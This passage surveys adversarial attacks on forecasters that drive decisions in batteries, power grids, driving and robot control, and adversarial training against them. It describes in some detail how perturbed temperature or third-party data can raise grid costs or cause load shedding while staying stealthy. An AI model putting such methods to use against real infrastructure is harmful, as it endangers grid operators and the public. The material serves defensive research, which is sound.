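
This problem has a finite answer only if the penalty is large enough. Let μ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of M, and let the attacker move a distance s along the matching eigenvector. The terms in s² add up to (μ₁ − λ_a)s². If λ_a is below μ₁, this grows without limit, so the attacker gains more by going further however far it has already gone. If λ_a is above μ₁, the penalty eventually outweighs the gain in every direction, and there is a single best perturbation:

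δ = (λ_a I − M)⁻¹ Wᵀ(Ψ + λ_f I)e₀

At λ_a = μ₁ the objective is still unbounded unless the clean error contributes nothing in the leading direction.

A case with a single number shows how sensitive the attack is near this threshold. Let W = 1, Ψ + λ_f = 10 and e₀ = 0.1, so the combined loss before the attack is 0.1. The best perturbation is 1/(λ_a − 10):

| λ_a | Perturbation | Error after attack | Combined loss |
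|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 12.1 |
| 10.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 1,020 |
| 10 or less | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |

Going from 20 to 11 roughly halves the penalty but makes the perturbation ten times as large.

The two kinds of limit also distribute perturbations differently across examples. With a hard budget, the attacker uses all of ε even on an example that the model forecasts perfectly. With a penalty above the threshold, the attacker moves the input in proportion to the clean error, so a perfectly forecast example is left unchanged and a day with three times the forecast error gets three times the perturbation. So no single penalty matches a given budget on every example. In the example above, a perturbation of 1.0 corresponds to λ_a = 11 when the clean error is 0.1, but to λ_a = 13 when it is 0.3.

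Limits on the decision relax the condition on λ_a. If the battery has maximum charging and discharging rates, even the worst permitted plan has a finite cost at the real demand, so the regret is bounded. Only the prediction term can then grow without limit, so it is enough for λ_a to exceed the largest eigenvalue of λ_f WᵀW, although the perturbation can still be very large.

Chen and Zhu (2019), in *State Attack on Autoregressive Models*, also penalise the squared size of each of the attacker's moves, but in their problem any positive penalty is enough to guarantee a finite answer. Their attacker tries to bring a forecast close to a chosen target, and so minimises the squared distance to the target plus the penalty, neither of which can be negative. With the numbers above, an attacker who wanted to shift the forecast by t would choose 10t/(10 + λ_a), which never exceeds t. When the forecaster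 and its surroundings are both linear, Chen and Zhu find the best sequence of moves with a standard formula from control theory.

### Climbing the gradient through the solver

Exact formulas are no longer available once the forecaster is a neural network or the decision has limits. The usual substitute is *projected gradient ascent*, which reuses the gradient from ordinary training but follows it back to the input instead of the parameters:

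1. Start from a perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Run the forecaster on x + δ, solve for the plan, and compute the combined loss at the real demand.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. The formula is the same as for training, with ∂ŷ/∂x in place of ∂ŷ/∂θ.
4. Move δ a short distance along this gradient, so that the loss rises.
5. If δ now exceeds the budget, project it back. For a Euclidean budget, this means shrinking δ to length ε. For a limit on each reading, it means clipping every entry to between −ε and ε.
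6. Repeat from the second step.

With an attack penalty, the program subtracts 2λ_aδ from the gradient and skips the projection. A designer can also train a second network to produce the perturbations directly.

An attacker doesn't always need access to the model's internals. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, one attack estimates the gradient by querying the forecaster with each temperature slightly raised and slightly lowered. With changes of up to 4°F, this increased a recurrent network's average error from 1.6% to 11.7% in 2019. Computing the changes on a substitute model that the researchers had trained gave an average error of 9.8%. Both attacks pushed the forecast up or down without using a gradient through the generator schedule.

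Gradient ascent has no starting direction where the gradient is zero. Li and colleagues approximate their general attack with a single step of length ε along the gradient at the uncorrupted series. If the forecast there is correct, the regret is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the attack returns the original series. Their theorem gives the largest possible damage in this same case. They suggest using second derivatives, but note that differentiating a convex solver twice was an open research topic in 2022.

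A simpler remedy is to start from a small random perturbation and take several steps. In the two-hour battery, suppose the attacker starts in the direction (1, −1), which is close to the least harmful one, and takes steps long enough that the starting point hardly matters. With a budget of 1, the regret rises from 0.20 to 1.80 after one step and to 1.89 after two, which is almost the maximum. These steps amount to repeatedly multiplying by Ψ and rescaling, a standard way to find a leading eigenvector. With a neural network or binding limits, the search isn't guaranteed to find the most harmful perturbation and can stop at a local maximum.

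A random start does not help if the decision problem is linear, because the regret is then flat almost everywhere. The attacker can follow only the gradient of the prediction term, so it looks for a large prediction error rather than one that causes high regret.

*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* shows how much an attacker can lose this way. In the study, a simulated factory can run at between half and one and a half times its normal power, and its schedule is based on forecasts of German electricity prices for November 2024. Following the forecasts cuts the electricity bill by 8.3% compared with running at constant power. An attacker who takes ten gradient steps to maximise squared forecast error barely affects the bill when each input can move by up to 0.1 standard deviations. Even at 0.5 standard deviations, the factory saves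 money.

The more damaging attack pushes the forecaster toward a particular wrong forecast, the day's price profile flipped around its average and amplified threefold, so that expensive hours look cheap. The attacker needs the forecaster's gradients but not the scheduler's. At 0.5 standard deviations, this attack wipes out the factory's savings, even though it causes a much smaller forecast error than the other attack. In the study, changes above 0.1 standard deviations count as easy to spot, and below that level the factory keeps about 90% of its savings.

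The SPO+ loss would also give the attacker a usable slope. But it is only an upper bound on regret, so an attacker could increase it without making the operator's decision worse.

### Pushing decisions to their limits

Instead of raising the cost, an attacker may want to break a limit, such as a battery's maximum charging rate or a cap on the total energy moved in and out over the week. Li and colleagues let the attacker maximise any differentiable function of the plan, and they test two: the largest single charge, max u_t, and the sum of the absolute charges, Σ|u_t|, which measures total energy use.

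On the PJM data, the attack on the largest charge increased it by an average of 5.5%, 20% and 53% with budgets of 2, 7 and 20. At the largest budget, the charge reached its permitted maximum in every run. The attack on total energy use increased it by 1.2%, 4.3% and 12% with the same budgets. The paper's abstract gives 13% for real electricity demand, but its results section reports that figure for the synthetic series. These percentages measure how much closer the plan came to a limit on energy use, not how often it broke one.

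The two attacks differ from each other and from the attack on cost. To raise the largest charge, the attacker only needs to alter the demand in a few hours around the existing peak. To raise total energy use, it shifts demand in almost every hour. Neither attack increases the operator's cost nearly as much as the attack along v₁, so an operator who watches only the cost could miss them. Training against the combined loss would not prepare a model for these attacks either, unless the cost included a penalty for approaching the limits.

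In power grids, the attacker can cause a violation by making the operator plan for too little demand. The temperature attacks of 2019 led to load shedding on about 30% of days and left the scheduled generators unable to change their output fast enough on 86% to 90% of days.

The attack may also leave the decision problem with no solution, which makes the regret, and therefore the combined loss, undefined. *Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) studies this failure in networks that predict the constraints of the decision problem as well as its costs. In one test, a network reads a traffic sign and outputs the rules for a car's speed as equations Au = b, which a solver must satisfy. The attacker alters the image of the sign until A is singular. The solver returns "not a number", and the car has no planned speed.

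Three ways of searching for such an image were tested. The simplest picks a target matrix with a row or column of zeros and uses gradient descent to find an input that produces it. This made the solver fail in 98% to 100% of attempts across all the tests, including a set of Sudoku puzzles. The second aims for the nearest singular matrix. It worked in at most 7% of attempts, because rounding errors left the matrix slightly non-singular, although a nearer target should in theory be easier to reach. The third uses gradient ascent to increase the condition number of A, which is the ratio of its largest to smallest singular value. It worked in 85% of attempts in one test and in none in two others.

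The attacker in these tests could change the image as much as it liked, as long as the pixel values stayed valid, so the success rates do not apply to a small budget ε. Wong and colleagues also propose a defence that raises the smallest singular values until the condition number is below a fixed bound. None of the three attacks made the defended solver fail. However, the defended solver uses an altered matrix, and its answer can be far from the original solution when A was close to singular, so the speed it gives the car may be unsafe.

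### A cost attack that hides in the forecast

The attacks described so far either reward forecast error or ignore it. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has a reason to keep that error small. *Vulnerability and Impact of Machine Learning-Based Inertia Forecasting* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack of this kind on forecasts of a grid's inertia. Inertia is the resistance to sudden frequency changes that comes from the heavy spinning parts of conventional generators. Wind and solar plants provide little of it, so operators use the forecast to decide which generators to run and how much reserve to hold.

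The attacker alters data that the forecaster takes from outside sources. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) notes that inertia forecasting relies on data, such as weather forecasts, that arrives through third parties. Chen and colleagues alter the data to raise the system's operating cost significantly while keeping the inertia forecast close to its original value. In case studies of Great Britain's power system, they found that the forecasting models were vulnerable to these attacks, which were stealthy and could transfer between models.

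In the notation used for the battery, this objective resembles the combined loss with a negative prediction weight. The attacker maximises eᵀΨe − κ‖e‖², where κ sets how much it values staying hidden. In the example with Ψ = diag(9, 1) and W = diag(1, 2), the objective equals 9 − κ for a full-budget attack on the expensive hour and 4 − 4κ for one on the cheap hour. The expensive hour is therefore the better target for every positive κ, whereas a large positive prediction weight λ_f makes the cheap hour the better target.

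*Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (Xu, Chu and Teng, 2025) cites the inertia study as an analysis of the worst-case effect on operating cost, and separately cites adversarial training as a way to improve robustness. The inertia attack measures how much damage is possible when the forecaster is fixed. Reducing that damage requires changing the forecaster's parameters in response to the attack.

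## Training the predictor against the attacker

Agarwal and colleagues train the forecaster and the attacker together, as opponents in a game. Their attacker is a neural network a with parameters φ. It takes a history x, such as the recent positions and speeds of a neighbouring car, and returns an altered history x̃. The forecaster predicts from x̃, the solver plans on that forecast, and a single number scores both players:

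V(θ, φ) = J(u(ŷ), y) − J(u(y), y) + λ_f ‖ŷ − y‖² − λ_a ‖x̃ − x‖²

with x̃ = a_φ(x) and ŷ = f_θ(x̃)

Training minimizes V over θ and maximizes it over φ, using the training examples. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is *zero-sum*. The first three terms of V are the combined loss, and the last applies the attack penalty λ_a, which must be large enough to keep the attack finite. Since x̃ doesn't depend on θ, the last term has no effect on the forecaster's update, which reduces the combined loss on the altered histories.

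### The loop

Both networks are small, with two fully connected layers each. The solver is a model predictive controller, which plans the next steps by minimising a quadratic cost under linear limits. Training goes as follows:

1. Train the forecaster on clean histories with squared error alone.
2. Run the attacker network on every history in the training set.
3. Forecast from the altered histories and solve the control problem for each forecast.
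4. Compute V at the real outcome, follow its gradient back through the solver, and update θ to lower V.
5. Alter the histories again, run them through the updated forecaster and the solver, and update φ to raise V.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the parameters settle, then check whether they meet the conditions for a local Nash equilibrium.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

A pair (θ*, φ*) is a *local Nash equilibrium* if neither player can improve its score with a small change of its own parameters. Formally, there must be some distance r such that, for every θ within r of θ* and every φ within r of φ*,

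V(θ*, φ) ≤ V(θ*, φ*) ≤ V(θ, φ*)

At a global equilibrium, the same inequalities hold for all parameters. Because the forecaster and attacker are neural networks, V has many local maxima and minima, so Agarwal and colleagues aim only for a local equilibrium. An attacker with very different parameters could still do far more damage to the trained forecaster, and a forecaster with very different parameters might withstand the attacks better.

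The equilibrium is also over the parameters of one attacker network, not over the perturbations themselves. A two-layer network that has to perturb every history can't produce the worst perturbation for each one, so a forecaster can be in equilibrium with it and still be vulnerable to an attack tailored to a single day.

To test for an equilibrium, the researchers check that both gradients are zero, that V doesn't curve downward in any direction of θ, and that it doesn't curve upward in any direction of φ. The curvature condition as stated is only necessary, although they call it sufficient. For example, θ³ − φ² passes every check at (0, 0), but lowering θ slightly below zero lowers the score, so the point isn't an equilibrium. A run that passes these checks has therefore found only a candidate equilibrium. The test would be sufficient if it required V to curve strictly upward in every direction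 of θ and strictly downward in every direction of φ.

Gradient steps may not reach an equilibrium. For example, V = θφ has its equilibrium at (0, 0). Starting from (1, 1) with a step size of 0.5, the forecaster moves to 0.5 and the attacker responds by moving to 1.25. The two then circle the origin, returning close to their starting point after about twelve rounds. Agarwal and colleagues cite a proof that gradient methods need not converge to a local Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games, and a 2019 update rule that does converge to one if one exists. They judged that rule too complex and slow because it uses second derivatives, so they used Adam, a standard gradient method.

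Some games allow a stronger guarantee. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning* (2023), the forecaster is the adversary and learns to propose futures in which the robot's plan would perform poorly. The score is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed. If both players use a "no-regret" strategy, one that does nearly as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight, they are certain to reach a point where neither could gain more than a small ε by switching. (This term comes from online learning and is unrelated to the regret of a decision.) The game V = θφ is bilinear too, and although the players circle forever, their average positions approach zero. The game with a forecaster network, an attacker network and a solver in between is not bilinear, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

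### Two experiments from 2022

Agarwal and colleagues tested the game on a synthetic time series and on lane changes. The synthetic series comes from an ARIMA process, in which each value depends on the previous one and on random shocks. The lane-change data come from 1,105 driving-simulator trials in which pairs of volunteers had to swap lanes within 135 metres. The forecaster predicts the trajectory the car should follow, and the controller tracks it. The attacker may alter only the recorded history of the other car.

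| | Synthetic series | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test examples | 4,000 and 1,000 | 500 and 100 |
| History and forecast, in steps | 25 and 25 | 20 and 20 |
| λ_f and λ_a | 2.0 each | 10.0 each |
| Rounds of training | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Shifted test data | shock variance of 0.05 instead of 0.01 | speeds above 35 m/s instead of below |
| Improvement over random-noise training on shifted data | 50.81% | 30.14% |

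The three baselines were a forecaster trained on the original data alone, one trained with more data of the same kind, and one trained with copies of the data with random noise added. The last two received as many extra examples as the game-trained forecaster. On shifted data, the game-trained forecaster beat all three, and its differences from the forecaster trained with random noise were statistically significant. It also did much better on histories altered by the trained attacker. On the original test data, it matched the forecaster trained on the original data alone and did slightly worse than the other two.

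The noise baseline may have been weak. The noise had a variance of 1 at every step, a hundred times the variance of the shocks that drive the synthetic series. Noise the same size as the attacker's perturbations would have been a better comparison. The test on altered histories also favours the game, because the attacks came from the attacker network that the forecaster had trained against. An attacker trained from scratch against the finished forecaster would have been a harder test.

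A bigger problem is that both percentages refer to the overall cost V, which includes the prediction term, so they don't show how much the regret fell. The control cost in these experiments is the squared distance between the state and the target plus the squared control effort, with equal weights. With this cost, regret can never exceed the squared forecast error. For example, if the state after one step equals the control u, the cost is (u − y)² + u², the best plan is half the forecast, and the regret is half the squared error. More steps and limits on the controls change this fraction but never raise it above one, because the controller always picks the reachable trajectory closest to the forecast, counting effort as part of the distance.

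With λ_f = 10, the regret is therefore at most one eleventh of the combined loss in the lane-change experiment. Eliminating it would have improved the score by at most about 9%, so most of the 30.14% improvement must come from more accurate forecasts. In the synthetic experiment, where λ_f = 2, regret is at most a third of the combined loss. Agarwal and colleagues report the control cost separately for two high-speed lane changes. The game-trained forecaster had the lowest cost in both, but two examples are weak evidence.

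No run isolates the effect of either loss term, so the experiments support training against an attacker but give little evidence about which loss to use. A run with λ_f = 0 would have shown what the prediction term contributes, and ordinary adversarial training on squared error would have shown what the regret term contributes. Agarwal and colleagues also report that convergence was slow in practice and sensitive to both weights.

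### A learned attacker or a fresh attack

Mądry and colleagues compute a new attack for every example each time it comes up in training, instead of training an attacker network. They use projected gradient ascent from a random starting point, with 7 steps for colour photographs and 40 for handwritten digits. A trained network attacks faster because it needs only one pass per example. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) also trains a model and an attack network in turn, and compares the learned attacks with the theoretical best ones. For classification, it compared them only by eye on two-dimensional toy data, so it is unclear how close learned attacks come to the best ones in larger problems.

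The two kinds of attacker also use different inputs. A fresh attack uses the real outcome y, because the gradient of the loss depends on it, while the attacker network of Agarwal and colleagues receives only the history. In the single-number case, where Ψ + λ_f = 10, λ_a = 20 and the clean error is 0.1, a fresh attack raised the combined loss from 0.1 to 0.4. If the clean error is instead +0.1 on half the days and −0.1 on the others, and nothing in the history indicates which, the network has no information about which direction would increase the error. A push of size δ then raises the average loss by 10δ² but incurs a penalty of 20δ², so the network's best option is to leave the history unchanged.

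With a linear forecaster and a penalty above the threshold, an attacker network can exploit only errors that are predictable from the history. A forecaster that has already learned the average outcome for each history has no such errors, so it would learn nothing new from the game. Like a real attacker, the network doesn't know tomorrow's demand, so it is arguably a more realistic opponent than the fresh attack, although the fresh attack is stricter.

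A model trained against a weak attacker can seem robust but fail against a stronger one. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained a large network for colour photographs on one-step attacks. It classified 95% of images correctly under those attacks and 0% under seven-step attacks. When trained on seven-step attacks, the same network classified 50% correctly under them. They also found that small networks trained against strong attacks predicted the same class for every image, even though they could learn the task from clean data. Training therefore needs both a strong attacker and a strong model. Neither network in the forecasting game was large.

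### Danskin's theorem

When the forecaster updates its parameters, the worst perturbation changes too, so it isn't obvious that the program can treat the perturbation as fixed while it computes the gradient. Danskin's theorem says when it can. Let φ(θ) now stand for the worst-case loss, the maximum of L(θ, δ) over all permitted δ. If L is smooth in θ and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

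∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, δ*)

The program can find the worst perturbation δ*, hold it fixed and take an ordinary gradient step on θ. It can ignore how δ* would change with θ because δ* is already the attacker's best choice, so small adjustments to it have almost no effect on the loss.

When several perturbations tie for the worst, the theorem gives the rate at which the worst-case loss changes in a direction h as the largest value of hᵀ∇_θ L among them. Mądry and colleagues concluded from this that a step against the gradient at any one of the worst perturbations must lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss at every learning rate.

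A one-hour forecast shows how this can happen. Let the forecast be wx + 2b, where x is the deviation of the temperature from normal, and take a day on which both x and the correct forecast are 0. Start with w = 1 and b = 0. The attacker can shift x by up to 1, and shifts of +1 and −1 are equally bad, each causing a squared error of 1. The table compares three updates with a step size of 0.1:

| Attack used for the update | Gradient for (b, w) | New worst-case loss |
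|---|---|---|
| +1 only | (4, 2) | 2.56 |
| Average over +1 and −1 | (0, 2) | 0.64 |
| None found, x left at 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |

Training on the shift of +1 lowers b to protect against overestimates, which makes the forecaster more vulnerable to a shift of −1. Training on the average of both attacks leaves b unchanged and makes the forecast less sensitive to temperature. When the two attacks tie, the worst-case loss has a kink and can rise in both directions. The original proof showed that this loss rises along the gradient, but it does not follow, as the proof claimed, that the loss must fall in the opposite direction.

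The last row shows a failure that *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes. If the attacker's search stops at a poor solution, the resulting gradient can be useless or even zero. The single-step battery attack that returned the original series failed this way.

Under a combined loss, different attacks can be equally harmful. In the battery problem without binding limits, this happens with +εv₁ and −εv₁ when the clean forecast is correct. An attack penalty above the threshold removes this tie, at least for a linear forecaster.

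The conditions of the theorem rarely hold exactly for neural networks. Common activation functions have kinks, and so do plans with limits. The search also finds only an approximate maximum, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply in that case. The paper adds that adversarial training still seems to work well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. Latorre and colleagues built a corrected update, which increased robustness faster early in training and was more stable than the standard method on colour photographs. But the standard method did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, two very common components, and the researchers say current theory can't explain why.

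The attacker network in the forecasting game is further from meeting these conditions. It takes only one gradient step per round, so the forecaster mostly trains on perturbations that are far from the worst case, which is one reason for the final equilibrium check.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object to the zero-sum form in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, arguing that algorithms based on it haven't made models robust enough. The combined loss gives a specific reason for the attacker and forecaster to have different objectives, since a large λ_f can train the model against the wrong attack. This problem would be avoided if the attacker maximised only regret while the forecaster minimised the combined loss. The game would then no longer be zero-sum, and the conditions that Agarwal and colleagues check would need to change.

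### The cost of the solver

This kind of training takes a lot of computation, most of it spent solving and differentiating small control problems, since the networks themselves are tiny. With an attacker network, each example needs two solves per round, one for the forecaster's update and one for the attacker's. The lane-change experiment, with 500 examples and 2,000 rounds, required about 2 million solves, and the synthetic one required about 4 million. Finding the best plan for the real outcome, u(y), adds little computation, because the program can compute it once per example and store it.

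A fresh attack with K gradient steps needs K solves, plus one for the forecaster's update. With the same data and number of rounds:

| Attacker | Solves per example and round | Lane changes | Synthetic series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Fresh attack, 7 steps | 8 | 8 million | 16 million |
| Fresh attack, 40 steps | 41 | 41 million | 82 million |

Training against a stronger attacker might take fewer rounds, so these figures are more reliable for comparing the computation per round than the computation for a whole run.

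*Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025) lists computation as a significant issue in training models on decision cost, even without an attacker, and proposes a method that needs less of it and performs similarly. Training takes more computation when one decision feeds into another, as in *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, where each training example has its own chain of optimisation problems. A chain of two problems doubles every number in the table.

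An attack on the forecast alone doesn't need the solver. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) trains a forecaster on gradient attacks that maximise prediction error, and stops each attack as soon as a detector would notice it. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) deals with missing inputs. Its training starts from parameters fitted to non-adversarial inputs, much like the pre-training in the forecasting game, and then searches for a new harmful pattern of missing data before each update. It also attacks the validation data and records the loss there, a check on robustness that the forecasting game lacked. Neither method can replace an attack on the decision loss if errors of equal size differ widely in regret, but both use attacks that take little enough computation that a designer could run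 them thousands of times per example.

### Attack once, then retrain

An alternative that takes less compute is to generate the attacks in advance. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, did this for robots that steer by camera. A vision network maps a scene to waypoints, which a controller follows. The attacker alters the scene through a renderer, a network that turns a short list of numbers v into an image. Changing v can move an obstacle or blur a runway's centre line, which produces more plausible images than changing individual pixels.

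The procedure picks a training scene and gives it an attacker of its own, a matrix that maps v to an altered version v̄. The matrix takes between 5 and 15 gradient steps to lower

−J(v̄) + κ ‖v̄ − v‖²

where J is the control cost and κ plays the role of the attack penalty. The program keeps the costliest scene found along the way. After doing this for thousands of scenes, it retrains the vision network on the original and altered scenes together.

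Only the attacker uses the decision cost. Retraining is ordinary supervised learning of the correct waypoints, so it needs no solver. In the simplest task, altering 10,000 scenes at 10 steps each took about 100,000 solves, a small fraction of what the forecasting game needed. The attackers are independent, so they can run in parallel. However, every attack targets the original network, and the retrained one may have new weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

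Agarwal and Chinchali tested three tasks: planning a route around obstacles, picking up a ball with a robot arm, and taxiing an aircraft along a runway. The shifted data contained larger obstacles in the first two tasks and night images in the third. Compared with training on random changes of brightness, contrast and the like, the improvements were:

| Task | Control cost, shifted data | Waypoint error, shifted data | Control cost, attacked data |
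|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | 33.6% | 66.1% | 49.9% |
| Robot arm | 29.1% | 37.1% | 36.2% |
| Aircraft | 36.2% | 89.2% | 41.7% |

Unlike the work on the forecasting game, this study reports the control cost by itself. It also counts collisions in the route-planning task. Of 2,200 shifted scenes, the robot hit an obstacle in 585 after training on the original data, 489 after training with random changes, and 422 after retraining on attacks. On ordinary scenes, it hit an obstacle in 321 after training with random changes and 334 after retraining on attacks, so retraining on attacks again made performance on the original data slightly worse.

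The paper gives a caveat to the aircraft result. The vision network had received no night images before the test, but the renderer had trained on them, which is why the attacker could produce night-like scenes.

A scene can also have a high cost without the model getting it wrong. Moving an obstacle into the robot's path changes the correct route, so in two of the tasks a separate planner had to compute new waypoints for the altered scenes. The attacker can then succeed by making the task harder even for a robot with perfect vision, which raises the cost but not necessarily the regret. Subtracting the cost of the correct plan in the altered scene would direct the search towards scenes that the model gets wrong.

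Every baseline in the study used random changes, extra data or a different way of learning image features. The study shows that deliberate attacks are better training material than random ones. Like the forecasting game, it does not show that the attacker needs access to the decision cost, because no baseline used attacks that maximise waypoint error.

### Driving studies since 2025

More recent driving studies mostly train the driving policy itself, by trial and error in a simulator. Because these studies have no separate forecast whose error could enter the loss, their results are relevant to training against an attacker but not to the combined loss.

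*RCG* (2025) trains a driver on dangerous scenes modelled on real crashes. It compares this driver with drivers trained on scenes from three earlier generators, using 400 base scenes and four training runs per method. It tests each driver on ordinary scenes and on scenes altered by each generator. This test is fairer than those in the 2022 studies because each driver also faces attackers it didn't train against. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) lets a designer adjust the generated scenes after training the generator, and uses a curriculum to control the order in which the driver sees them.

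*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) generates only scenes in which a crash can be avoided, since an unavoidable crash teaches the driving policy nothing. A policy trained on replayed traffic alone crashed in 18.65% of normal scenes and 40.31% of adversarial ones. Training on solvable attacks, chosen to suit the policy's current ability, reduced these rates to 11.80% and 31.37%. Unlike the models of 2022, the policy improved in normal traffic too. Solvable scenes also worked better than unrestricted attacks. Regret similarly excludes losses that no decision could avoid.

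Some recent work generates attacks without training on them. *KG-ASG* (2026) revises a dangerous scene up to five times based on how a driver responds, but never updates the driver. Its results can show where a driver is weak, though someone else would have to retrain it.

The work most similar to the forecasting game is *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which sets a planner against a model of the surrounding traffic in a zero-sum game. The score rewards progress and penalises collisions and leaving the road, and the planner must also keep its ability to drive normally. According to the paper, the ideal version of this game is not directly tractable, and enforcing the constraints directly during attacks can produce an averaged or overly cautious planner that drives worse in ordinary traffic.

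## Choosing the weights

Training against an attacker with the combined loss involves up to three weights, and each one controls a different trade-off. The prediction weight λ_f determines how much decision cost the designer will accept in exchange for a more accurate forecast. The attack penalty λ_a, or a hard budget ε in its place, determines how severe an attack the model prepares for. The clean weight α is the share of the training objective that comes from unaltered data, so it trades performance on ordinary days against protection on attacked ones:

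objective = α × (combined loss on clean data) + (1 − α) × (combined loss under attack)

The objective of the forecasting game has no clean weight. Agarwal and colleagues chose the other two weights by experiment.

### A margin against false reports

The effect of λ_f is easiest to see in a problem with only one number to learn. A company orders stock to meet demand, which it knows only from a report. An attacker can raise or lower the report by up to 1 unit, so the report is the true demand plus δ, with |δ| ≤ 1. The company's forecast is the report plus a learned margin b, and it orders what it forecasts. Each missing unit costs 9 and each surplus unit costs 1. A perfect forecast costs nothing, so decision cost and regret are the same.

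The forecast error is δ + b. The best margin follows in four steps:

1. Find the worst attacks. For any fixed b, the combined loss is a convex function of δ, so its maximum is at one of the two ends, δ = 1 or δ = −1.
2. Write down the loss at each end. An inflated report leaves a surplus of 1 + b, and the loss is (1 + b) + λ_f(1 + b)². A deflated report leaves a shortage of 1 − b, and the loss is 9(1 − b) + λ_f(1 − b)².
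3. Balance the two. A larger margin raises the first loss and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal.
4. Solve for b. Since (1 + b)² − (1 − b)² = 4b, the equation becomes 10b + 4λ_f b = 8.

This gives

b = 8 / (10 + 4λ_f)

| λ_f | Margin b | Worst cost | Worst squared error | Cost without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 3.24 | 0.80 |
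| 1 | 0.57 | 3.86 | 2.47 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 7.56 | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| infinite | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Raising λ_f from 0 to 1 reduces the worst squared error by 24% but more than doubles the worst cost. Using squared error alone makes the worst cost five times its value at λ_f = 0.

The last column shows that the company pays for the margin, which protects it against attacks, even on days without one. With λ_f = 0, surplus stock costs it 0.80 on each of those days. The clean weight controls this cost directly, while a larger λ_f lowers it only as a side effect of making the forecast more accurate.

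### Ordinary days and attacked days

Weighting clean performance against robustness comes from image classification. Adversarial logit pairing averaged the losses on clean and attacked images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) later gave the trade-off a theoretical basis in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's error under attack into the images it misclassifies even without an attack and the images it classifies correctly but that a permitted change could push across the decision boundary.

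Their toy example shows how much accuracy on clean data can conflict with accuracy under attack. The correct label alternates between two classes in narrow stripes along a line, and an attacker can move any point into the next stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no mistakes on clean data but is always wrong under attack. One that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time in both cases.

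Their training method, TRADES, minimises

loss on the clean image + w × (largest difference between the outputs for the clean and altered images)

where w is the weight on robustness (1/λ in their notation). On the colour photographs of CIFAR10, a mid-sized network gave these results in 2019:

| w | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
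| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On handwritten digits, the same change in w lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. The right weight therefore depends on the task. NIST still counted the loss of accuracy as a drawback in 2025.

The second term of TRADES doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with such data, which adds another weight to choose.

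TRADES would not help the company in the ordering example if its second term compared clean and attacked forecasts. A false report shifts the forecast by δ whatever the margin b is, so that term would be the same for every b. Training would set the margin to zero, and the worst attack would cost 9. When shortages and surpluses have different costs, the attacked part of the objective has to include the decision cost.

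Xu, Wang and Teng (2023), in *E2E-AT*, did this for a load forecaster that guides generator dispatch on a small test grid. Their formula gives α to the clean data, but their results fit the opposite convention, so the table uses the clean weight as defined here. The costs are for test data, with the same attack budget in training and testing:

| Clean weight | Cost on clean data | Cost under attack |
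|---|---|---|
| 1 (no attacks in training) | 220 | 2,366 |
| 0.5 | 281 | 972 |
| 0 | 429 | 756 |

Giving half the weight to attacked data cut the cost under attack by 59% and raised the cost on clean data by 28%. Giving all the weight to attacked data cut the cost under attack by a further 22% but raised the cost on clean data by another 53%.

The best α also depends on the size of the attack. In a smaller experiment, which measured costs on the training samples, the model with equal weights had a lower cost than the attack-only model on clean data (203 against 219) and under attacks with half the training budget (439 against 445). Under attacks with the full budget, the attack-only model did better (745 against 790).

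### Why the weights cannot be tuned one at a time

Adding a clean weight to the ordering example changes what λ_f does. For λ_f above zero, the best margin is

b = [(1 − α)(9 + 2λ_f) − α] / 2λ_f

unless this is negative, in which case b is zero, or above 8/(10 + 4λ_f), in which case b stays at that value. The resulting margins are:

| Clean weight α | λ_f = 0 | λ_f = 1 | λ_f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
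| 0 to 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | anything from 0 to 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

Raising λ_f shrinks the margin in the first row, but in the last row, raising it from 1 to 10 creates a margin where there was none. At α = 0.95, the attack has so little weight that, on cost alone, a margin adds more than it saves. But a small margin noticeably reduces the large squared error under attack and adds almost nothing to the squared error on clean days, so it lowers the combined loss when λ_f is large enough.

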